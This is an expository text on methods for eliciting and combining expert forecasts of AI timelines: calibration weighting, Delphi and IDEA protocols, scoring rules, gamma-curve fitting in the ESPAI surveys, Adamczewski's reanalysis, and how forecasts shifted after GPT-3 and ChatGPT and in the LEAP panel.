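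Let $p_i$ be those ideal shares, $s_i$ the actual shares and $N$ the number of test questions. The analyst calculates

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $D$ at least this large by bad luck.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For Anna, one true value falls below her range, one above it, and four within it on each side of her median. Her $D$ is 0.9 and her calibration score is 0.83. Ben gives narrower ranges, and three true values fall below them, three above, and two within them on each side of his median. His $D$ is 15 and his calibration score is 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration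 score is below a cut-off, such as 0.05, gets no weight. With that cut-off, Ben gets no weight despite his narrow ranges, and the forecast uses only Anna's answers.

Researchers disagree about whether these weights beat a plain average. The weights did better in early comparisons, but Robert Clemen pointed out in 2008 that analysts had used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When he left out questions in turn and predicted them with weights based on the rest, the weights had no clear advantage. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with 33 newer studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when the questions were split into separate sets. This is good evidence that the weights help within a set of similar questions, though Cooke invented the method.

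It's weaker evidence for HLMI, because nobody has suitable test questions. An analyst could ask AI researchers to predict next year's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts these well may have no special insight into when machines will do every job. LEAP's organisers plan to compare members' short-range accuracy with their long-range forecasts. This will show whether the accurate members expect faster or slower progress, but not whether they are right about the distant future. Test questions also take time, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) consider how to identify skilled forecasters when organisers can't wait months or pose a hundred questions that resolve soon. Their alternatives to a track record include measures of how people behave while forecasting and how their answers compare with other people's.

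### Private estimates, then discussion

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the loudest or most senior person. Each expert answers privately. A coordinator then circulates the group's answers, usually with anonymous reasons, and the experts may revise their own. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the median or average of the final answers.

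Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these experiments asked students questions of fact, and someone in the group may have known roughly the right answer. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about HLMI, and the circulated median is itself an anchor. Agreement after several rounds may mean that people have shared good reasons or only that they have moved towards the median.

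The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and others developed in Australia, is designed to keep the useful part of discussion. Experts first research the question and answer it on their own. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them, mainly to clarify the question and share evidence, without having to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

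In the four-step protocol, experts give the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this wording in three studies with 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. After the analysts adjusted the ranges to a common 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.

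Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried the full protocol on 76 people, who forecast 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved both individual and group judgements, and the group average was nearly always more accurate than individual judgements. Participants worked remotely, so this kind of elicitation doesn't require a meeting. For AI timelines, discussion might help most by exposing misreadings of the questions, for example about whether "all occupations" includes physical work.

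### What a survey of thousands gives up

In his review, Morgan argues that a good protocol for eliciting expert judgments takes months to develop and needs testing on people who resemble the experts. The interviewer then spends several hours with each expert, going through the evidence and challenging their answers. If an expert gives a narrow range, the interviewer might ask them to imagine that the truth lies outside it and explain how that happened. Experts often widen their range after finding a plausible explanation. Morgan also warns against treating experts like a sample of voters, because the share who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct.

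A 16-minute questionnaire leaves no time for follow-up questions. An interviewer would notice if a respondent thought three probabilities had to add up to 100%. They could also ask the same person about HLMI and FAOL, point out that the dates were 70 years apart, and find out why. ESPAI has surveyed more than 3,500 people since 2022, but its results don't explain the gap.

The main obstacles to long interviews are finding skilled interviewers and persuading busy researchers to give up an afternoon. The total expert time needed is a smaller problem. If 16 minutes is typical, the 2,778 respondents in 2023 spent about 740 hours on the survey, enough for 370 two-hour interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which future events would change their minds about the risk of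 AI causing human extinction. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged that the questions resolving by 2030 would be, on average, nine times as informative about that risk as popular questions from forecasting sites. But the team considers the large amount of labour required a primary limitation and recommends shorter interviews in future.

A small set of interviews also can't measure what the whole field thinks, and Morgan's objection doesn't apply to a mass survey used for that purpose. Researchers could combine the two methods by holding a few dozen interviews before a large survey to find out what respondents think the questions mean. ESPAI's designers interviewed AI researchers and students about their new questions, but they kept most of the old wording so they could compare results across years.

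### Rewarding answers that nobody can check yet

LEAP is a compromise between the interview and the quick questionnaire. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on five or six questions and write down their reasons. They receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons.

For questions that resolve, LEAP uses *proper scoring rules*, under which people expect the best score when they report what they really believe. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose a member believes an event has a 30% chance. If they report 30%, their expected penalty is

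$$0.3 \times (1-0.3)^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.25 if they report either 10% or 50%. Murphy and colleagues note that this incentive to report one's true belief can fail if only the top scorers win large prizes, since an extreme forecast gives a better chance of coming first.

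A prize for predicting AI's share of US electricity use in 2040 won't motivate many people in 2026. To partly address this, LEAP also asks about 2027 and 2030, which gives its members a nearer reason to think carefully about the trend. Where no reliable data will exist, the institute plans to ask the panel at the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value and score the old forecasts against that, so scoring still has to wait until then.

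The remaining option is to score members against each other's forecasts now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for adding such measures when feedback on accuracy is slow. LEAP's first three rounds didn't use them. When the institute published its methods in November 2025, it was still running experiments to choose a measure, and reciprocal scoring was a candidate.

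In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide forecasters into teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If you think the other team is competent and hard-working, your best guess at its median is your best guess at the truth. The organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in.

Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised one random group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, which is called reciprocal scoring. A third group knew that its prizes would be awarded at random, so it had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower means more accurate, reciprocal scoring did about as well as direct rewards for accuracy (median scores of −0.52 and −0.53), and both beat no incentive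 (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than direct rewards (−0.51 against −0.61), but still better than no incentive (−0.32).

The result may not carry over to HLMI, because participants were trying to match people with a record of accuracy on similar questions, and nobody has such a record on transformative AI. Karger and colleagues also show that the method can reward a low-effort answer if everyone expects everyone else to give it. Their remedy is to include forecasters whom the others trust to put in the effort. For AI timelines, a famous date such as 2047 would be easy to agree on, so reciprocal scoring could strengthen an anchor even among people who doubt it.

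Private information creates another problem. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model would lose money by using that knowledge if the other team didn't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if 50 people each have a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure article that anyone might come across, but not for a company secret that the other team's members may have no chance of finding.

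## How individual answers become one forecast

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 ESPAI forecast of "50% by 2047" from 1,714 sets of three answers to a questionnaire that didn't mention 2047. Other reasonable ways of combining the same answers give different forecasts.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Some respondents give the probability for a particular year, such as 2043, while others give the year when they think the chance will reach a particular level, such as 50%. The analysts can't average these answers directly, so they draw a curve through or near each person's three answers to get a probability for every year.

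Since the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues have used gamma distributions for this. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. The probability of arrival around year $t$ is proportional to

$$t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}$$

where $t$ counts from the date of the survey. If $k$ is above 1, the yearly probability starts at zero, climbs to a single peak and then tails off slowly. If $k$ is 1 or less, it falls from the start. Let $F(t)$ be the total probability up to year $t$. For a respondent who pairs the years $t_1, t_2, t_3$ with the probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$, a computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make

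$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible.

Take a respondent who answers "10 years, 10%; 25 years, 50%; 80 years, 90%". A curve with $k = 2$ and $\theta = 16$ is close to the best fit, and for these values

$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{16}\right)e^{-t/16}$$

The fitted curve gives 13% at 10 years, 46% at 25 and 96% at 80. The fit is imperfect because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three.

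The fitted curve also assigns probabilities that the respondent never gave. This person left a 10% chance that HLMI would take more than 80 years, and may have meant that it would never arrive. The curve leaves 4% for more than 80 years and about 0.1% for more than 150. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a belief that HLMI might be impossible. *Forecasting AI Progress* warns readers to remember this when interpreting the distant part of the curve.

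Entering "never" as 100 million years doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone gives ordinary dates for a 10% and a 50% chance and answers "never" for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers will reach almost 100% by any date in the distant future, so it misses the third answer by about ten percentage points whether "never" stands for ten thousand years or 100 million. This helps explain why Grace and colleagues found that the size of the number didn't affect their results.

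To allow for the possibility that artificial general intelligence never arrives, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel two questions in spring 2026. The first was how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the second was in what year, assuming that this happens. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming that agreement comes before 2100 must reach 62.5%. The experts' median answers to the second question put 75% at 2065, so the 62.5% point falls around 2057, and taking 2050 as the even-odds date is about seven years too early.

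### Averaging the curves

The headline date is the year when the average of all these curves reaches 50%. An analyst could instead take the median probability for each year, which can give a different date. Suppose only three people answered:

| Chance of HLMI by | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Dora | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Emil | 10% | 20% | 32% | 52% |
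| **Mean** | 40% | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| **Median** | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |

For 2040 the mean is (90 + 20 + 10)/3 = 40%, while the median is Dora's 20%. The mean reaches 50% in 2050 and the median in 2060, so choosing one over the other changes the headline date by ten years. By 2080 the median is higher than the mean, because Emil's low probability pulls the mean down.

Chen's answer for 2040 strongly affects the mean but has almost no effect on the median. If it fell from 90% to 30%, the mean would drop from 40% to 20%, but the median would stay at 20%.

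If we averaged the dates at which people reach 50%, a few very distant dates would outweigh all the others. In the raw 2023 data that Adamczewski reports, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI is 20 years away, but the mean is 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean is about 457,000 years, which is what four answers of "never" would produce among 875 people.

The median of the dates has no such trouble, and it agrees with the median of the probabilities. The median probability for 2060 is at least 50% only if at least half the respondents have reached 50% by then. In that case at least half of their 50% dates fall in or before 2060, so the median date does too. (With an even number of respondents, the two can differ slightly, depending on how the analyst defines the middle.)

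### The case for each rule

If you picked a respondent at random and adopted their beliefs, the mean would be your chance of seeing HLMI by a given year. It uses every answer, including those from a minority who may have noticed something the majority missed.

Means also add up to 100% when people divide 100% among several scenarios. Suppose three people divide it among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and their answers are 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70. The mean for each scenario is 33.3%, but the median for each is 20%, so the medians total only 60%. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most LEAP questions but use means for questions like this one.

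One argument for the median is that some extreme answers are mistakes or jokes, and a few of them can move the mean a long way when the true probability is small. Among people asked in 2023 about fixed years, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12.3% and the median was 2%. A government deciding whether to prepare for full automation by 2043 would get a figure about six times as high if it used the mean instead of the median.

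The median can also hide a large minority. If 51 people give a 1% chance and 49 give 99%, the median is 1%. If two people then switch from 1% to 99%, the median jumps to 99%. The mean moves only from 49% to 51%, which seems a much better description of what happened.

Some forecasting researchers prefer a third rule, the geometric mean of odds, because the ordinary mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who answer 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5%, and if the lower answer falls to 0.1% the mean is still about 5%. The third rule converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the two odds and takes the square root. Converted back to a probability, the result is 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This greater sensitivity is an improvement if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it, but not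 if they were overconfident, as Tetlock's experts often were.

The rule also fails on ESPAI's data. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such value can force the combined result to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could avoid this only by capping extreme values, and the choice of cap largely determined the answer. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the results roughly matched the ordinary mean. He considers those caps too severe because the survey includes questions about when people would give 10% and 90%.

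For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues took the median of respondents' shape parameters and, separately, of their scale parameters. These two numbers define the group's curve, which need not resemble any one person's. They had planned to use ESPAI's method but switched because they found evidence that the new one gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. They also ran the original analysis, and the year with a 50% chance was very close, though the new curve was steeper. They applied the new method to the 2016 answers too, which is why they report 2058 for that survey while Grace and colleagues report 2061.

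Nobody can check which rule for combining answers works best for HLMI. The mean summarizes the beliefs of a divided group better than the median does, because it keeps the disagreement in the forecast, but the median is more suitable for showing the view of a typical respondent.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results to find out how much these decisions matter, starting with the curves. The typical gamma fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three of a respondent's answers, it often matched two and missed the 10% or 90% answer. For example, one respondent put the chance of the event at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

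The cause is that the method squares the gap between two probabilities, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere. But going from 50% to 55% is a small change, while going from 94% to 99% cuts the chance that the event won't happen from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski tried log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass exactly through all three answers.

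Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, though he suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. Poor curve-fitting is therefore a serious problem when studying individual respondents but a minor one for the combined forecast.

Replacing the mean with the median had a larger effect. It left the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL about the same, but it lowered the early probabilities and raised the late ones, as in the example with Chen, Dora and Emil. The resulting curve is steeper, which implies more confidence about when the event will happen.

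Adamczewski then pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers. Fewer people had answered the FAOL question, so he resampled those answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

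(The published FAOL median is 2116, slightly later than the figure in Adamczewski's table.)

Pooling accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073, since the switch to medians hardly affected the 50% dates. The effect of the median appears in the 80% dates in the last column. Pooling alone would have put the combined date between 2110 and 2843, because the average of two curves always lies between them, but the date is 2103. The original method puts the 80% date for FAOL at 2843 because a substantial minority of respondents give full automation a low probability even by 2500, which keeps the mean below 80% for centuries. That minority doesn't hold down the median once most respondents are nearly certain.

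Of these changes, Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves and moderate confidence in the pooling. His confidence in the median is "very low", and he chose it mainly because it gives the same result for dates and probabilities.

Pooling is the most debatable step. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember one number whatever the analysts do. He adds that ESPAI already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely. But those two formats concern the same event by definition, and some respondents may have had good reasons to treat HLMI and FAOL as different. For those people, 2073 is a compromise between two questions rather than a forecast of either event, and the equal weights are also a choice.

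AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the work as an improvement on the earlier analysis. Adamczewski also published his code, so others can test further variations. Before that, an analyst had to run files by hand in an undocumented order.

A forum post publicised the reanalysis under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The experts hadn't changed their answers, but most readers had never heard about the FAOL ones. Adamczewski would rather not publicise a single year. As a short summary, he suggests that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

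### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

The thin shaded band around the average curve in ESPAI's graphs shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The analysts make the band by bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample from the respondents, so that some people appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the average curve. For the 2016 survey, it did this 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year.

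People can disagree completely and still produce a narrow band. Suppose half of 1,714 respondents give HLMI a 0% chance by some year and the other half give it 100%. The average is 50%, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{50}{\sqrt{1714}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The band would run from about 48% to 52%, although nobody gave an answer anywhere near it.

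The actual answers on HLMI in 2023 varied widely. In this table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the figure in the first column, and 15% answered at or above the figure in the last.

| HLMI question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
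| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Some respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and just as many didn't give it a 50% chance until 2073 or later. Respondents were even more divided on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large group gave it a probability near zero and another gave it a probability near 100%. The average for those years falls between the two groups, at a probability few respondents gave.

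Adamczewski's own graph replaces the thin band with one that covers the middle half of respondents. This band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire graph.

A combined curve can be wide because each person is unsure or because confident people disagree. An average of 40% for 2040 might come from a hundred people who all say 40%, or from forty who are certain that HLMI will have arrived and sixty who are certain that it won't. LEAP asks each member for a range as well as a best guess, so Murphy and colleagues could separate the two sources. Across their questions, members' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between members for 51%. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come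 from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts expected more than half and another quarter expected less than 10%.

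## What repeated surveys show about changing beliefs

Repeating a survey can show whether researchers' beliefs respond to events. ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following 14 months. To interpret that pattern, we need to know whether researchers changed their minds or the survey reached different researchers.

### Changed minds and changed samples

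ESPAI draws a new sample in each round (a *repeated cross-section*), while LEAP surveys the same people each time (a *panel*).

Suppose academics expect HLMI in 30 years and people in industry expect it in 20. A sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 25 years. If 80% of the next sample works in industry, the average falls to 22 years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Analysts can correct for this if they know where respondents work, but not for differences they haven't measured.

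Because turnover in AI research is high, comparing the 2016 and 2023 surveys largely means comparing two generations of researchers. The 2023 respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so at least half of them had not yet entered it when the 2016 survey took place.

A panel also measures change more precisely, because a person who is always optimistic is optimistic in both rounds, and this cancels out when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of people's answers, $n$ the number of people in each round and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds. The variance of the measured change is

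$$\frac{2s^2}{n} \text{ for two fresh samples, and } \frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n} \text{ for a panel.}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.7, a panel of 90 people measures the change as precisely as two fresh samples of 300.

People who drop out of a panel may have changed their minds differently from those who stay. Members who remember their last answer may repeat it to seem consistent. A panel also misses newcomers, so after some years it no longer represents the field. Running a panel and a fresh sample together is the safest design, as Baobao Zhang and colleagues did in 2019.

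### Did surveys register GPT-3?

The HLMI date in ESPAI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round. Between the two rounds, in June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code after seeing a few examples. Commentators sometimes claim that AI researchers brought their forecasts forward in response, but a one-year difference gives little support to this.

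The change looks larger when measured in years of waiting than by forecast date. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier.

An unchanged median date would still imply that respondents had become more optimistic about AI progress. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and so perhaps a 6% chance of arriving before 2022. Once those years had passed without HLMI, the updated median should have been the date when the 2016 curve reached 53%, which is the 6% ruled out plus half of the remaining 94%. The curve rose by about one percentage point a year, so someone who had learned nothing else since 2016 should have moved their median from 2061 to about 2064. The 2022 respondents' median was about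 four years earlier than that, which is a small response to six years of AI research, of which GPT-3 was only a part.

Zhang's survey comes closer to showing opinion just before the release. Most people answered in September and October 2019, and the rest in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 50% date of 2060 for the new sample, close to the team's figure of 2058 for the 2016 answers. The team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, received 84 replies, and matched 49 of them to earlier answers in the same format. The 50% date for those 49 people had moved from 2062 to 2076.

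Zhang and colleagues interpret the fresh sample's answers as a sign of stability, but that sample was asked about an easier target. Its respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the 2016 respondents had to consider every task. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher's team, forecasts for 99% of tasks were 25 years later than those for 90%. If the fresh sample paid attention to the definition, then giving the same date for an easier target means they were more pessimistic than the 2016 respondents. The panel's answers, which were to the 2016 wording, also suggest a shift toward pessimism.

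Experts' forecasts may therefore have moved later until 2019 and then moved back by 2022, partly because of GPT-3, but the evidence is weak. The panel's 14-year shift was not statistically significant, and the gap between ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL dates suggests that respondents don't reliably work out what a definition implies. Even if forecasts did move back, other AI advances between 2019 and 2022 could have been the cause.

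Answers to another ESPAI question also show no sign of a reaction to GPT-3. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents in 2016 thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of the time they had worked in it. In 2022, two years after GPT-3's release, 56% thought so.

No other expert survey seems able to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom's survey and Gruetzemacher's both came before GPT-3 and have no comparable later round, and LEAP began five years after GPT-3.

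Researchers seem to have noticed progress in language models before GPT-3, but it affected their answers about writing rather than their HLMI dates. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 the date was 2034, a change that Zhang and colleagues think may reflect the language models of the time. A researcher could reasonably conclude that machines will soon write novels without changing their forecasts for surgery or plumbing, which HLMI also requires.

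### The shift after ChatGPT

The large change came between AI Impacts' survey of researchers in June to August 2022 and its next one in October 2023. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for FAOL from 2164 to 2116. In its summary of the results, AI Impacts calls the gap between the surveys "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, in November 2022. There were also two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation.

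Chance is unlikely to explain the two changes. Grace and colleagues tested both among people in the fixed-probabilities format and got p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL. The change in format can't explain the HLMI result either, because the wait fell by 12 years in both formats between 2022 and 2023, from 29 to 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and from 46 to 34 in the fixed-years format.

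A change in the sample is harder to rule out. Adding four venues made almost no difference to the HLMI date, but most of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022. Still, the field's membership doesn't change enough in 14 months to produce a 13-year shift by itself, so most of the shift probably came from researchers changing their minds. AI Impacts could check this by comparing the answers of people who responded in both years.

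The FAOL change of 48 years sounds far more dramatic than the HLMI change of 13, but they are similar as proportions of the wait:

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 37 years | 24 years | 35% |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 28 years | 14 years | 50% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

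The FAOL date has also been less steady. It rose by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, so more than half of the drop that followed only reversed that rise.

### Why the narrower milestones moved so little

Forecasts for narrower milestones seem to have changed less. For the 32 milestones that appeared in identical form in 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average. If researchers had really become more optimistic about AI, they should presumably have brought forward their dates for particular tasks as well.

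But near-term dates can't move much earlier, and most of these milestones were less than ten years away. Suppose respondents in 2022 expected a milestone in seven years, and 14 months later their expected wait was 35% shorter, as it was for HLMI. The new wait would be about 4.6 years, which makes the date only a little over a year earlier. A milestone three years away would move slightly later, because a 35% cut removes less than the 14 months that had passed. An average shift of one year is therefore roughly what we would expect if researchers had shortened all their forecasts in the same proportion.

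A similar problem affects the longer comparison. Of 18 milestones that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. The later dates don't necessarily show growing pessimism during a period of rapid progress, because AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could already do. If the 2016 date for a task was 2021, the earliest possible answer in 2023 was "zero years", which would count as a two-year delay. Respondents in the fixed-years format couldn't give that answer, because the nearest year they saw was ten years away. They could give a 100% chance within ten years, but the fitted curve then determined when in that decade the task became feasible.

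This can't explain all of the later dates. Researchers also expected machines to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons later than they had in 2016, and the date for surgeons was never close to the present. Of the four occupations the survey names, only AI research had an earlier date than in 2016. Researchers had evidently become somewhat less optimistic about automating physical and face-to-face work.

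Forecasts for HLMI and for the milestones can also move in different directions over the longer run. In 2019 the forecasts for some milestones moved much earlier, while the HLMI date did not change. By 2023 the HLMI date was much earlier than in 2016, while the dates for most milestones were later. Respondents don't seem to base their HLMI forecast on forecasts for particular tasks, which makes it harder to say what evidence would change it.

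### Learning, or a reaction to the news

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes the 2023 results as a sign that ChatGPT surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else. In 2022, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027; a year later, they said 2025. The shift was sensible if they had learned something new from ChatGPT. But a famous event can also shift forecasts because it is easy to remember, even when it provides little new evidence.

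The timing gives some reason to suspect this. ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance than GPT-3 had been. Machine-learning researchers had had access to similar models for two years, and many must have used them. If they had been weighing the technical evidence as it came in, more of the shift should have appeared by the summer of 2022. The biggest change that winter was in how many people were talking about AI. The near-uniform cut of about a third in the 50% dates also looks more like a general feeling that everything is coming sooner than like a conclusion about what language models can do.

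On the other hand, the technology also advanced during those 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. A survey in January 2023 could have separated the effect of ChatGPT's fame from that of GPT-4's abilities, but AI Impacts didn't run one.

The differences among milestones suggest that respondents learned at least something. Grace and colleagues rank the near-term milestones by how much earlier their forecast dates became. Those near the top include writing a bestselling novel, translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing simple Python code. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and playing StarCraft are near the bottom. This is roughly what we would expect from people who had spent a year watching language models improve. Writing a good high-school history essay is also near the bottom, even though ChatGPT can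 do it, perhaps because its date was already too close to move much.

The respondents' views on risk also suggest that they didn't simply absorb the public mood. Warnings about catastrophe were prominent in 2023, yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. In both years, the median respondent thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

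If researchers had overreacted to ChatGPT, their dates should have moved later again by 2024, once the excitement had faded. The 2024 ESPAI round shows no sign of this. AI Impacts summed up its results as "sooner than we thought". That summary doesn't specify how much sooner, or whether it applies to HLMI, FAOL or both, so we can't tell whether the pace of revision had slowed. The Metaculus date for general AI also kept moving earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

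These later rounds make it less likely that the 2023 respondents were briefly overreacting, but they don't prove that the respondents had good reasons. More news after 2023 could have kept the forecasts from returning to their earlier levels.

### What LEAP's panel shows

LEAP gives the first sizeable measurement of how the same people's expectations about AI have changed. In its first round, in summer 2025, members forecast how important AI would be to society by 2040, and they answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

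The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each member divides 100% probability among the levels, and the analysts calculate an expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results.

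According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both rounds. It also reports the change among members of the public.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability from "century" to "millennium", or ten points from "decade" to "millennium". That is a noticeable but modest change for nine months. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "decade" in 2025 to "century".

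Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. They may have taken in new evidence faster. They had also started lower, and LEAP members see the panel's results, so some may have moved towards the experts' view because the experts held it. Their agreement makes that view more credible only if they reached a similar view from the evidence.

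The averages also hide a lot of movement by individuals. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise. It seems unlikely that one person in nine had good reason to become so much less impressed by AI in nine months, so some of the individual movement is probably noise from people answering differently on different days. The institute could estimate this noise by asking some members again after two weeks, when little of substance would have changed.

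This comparison concerns AI's impact by a fixed year and doesn't show how members' forecasts of when general AI will arrive have changed. The same round also asked for those forecasts, so answers from future rounds can be compared with them.

A survey's background information can go out of date before the survey closes. In this survey, members were forecasting a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

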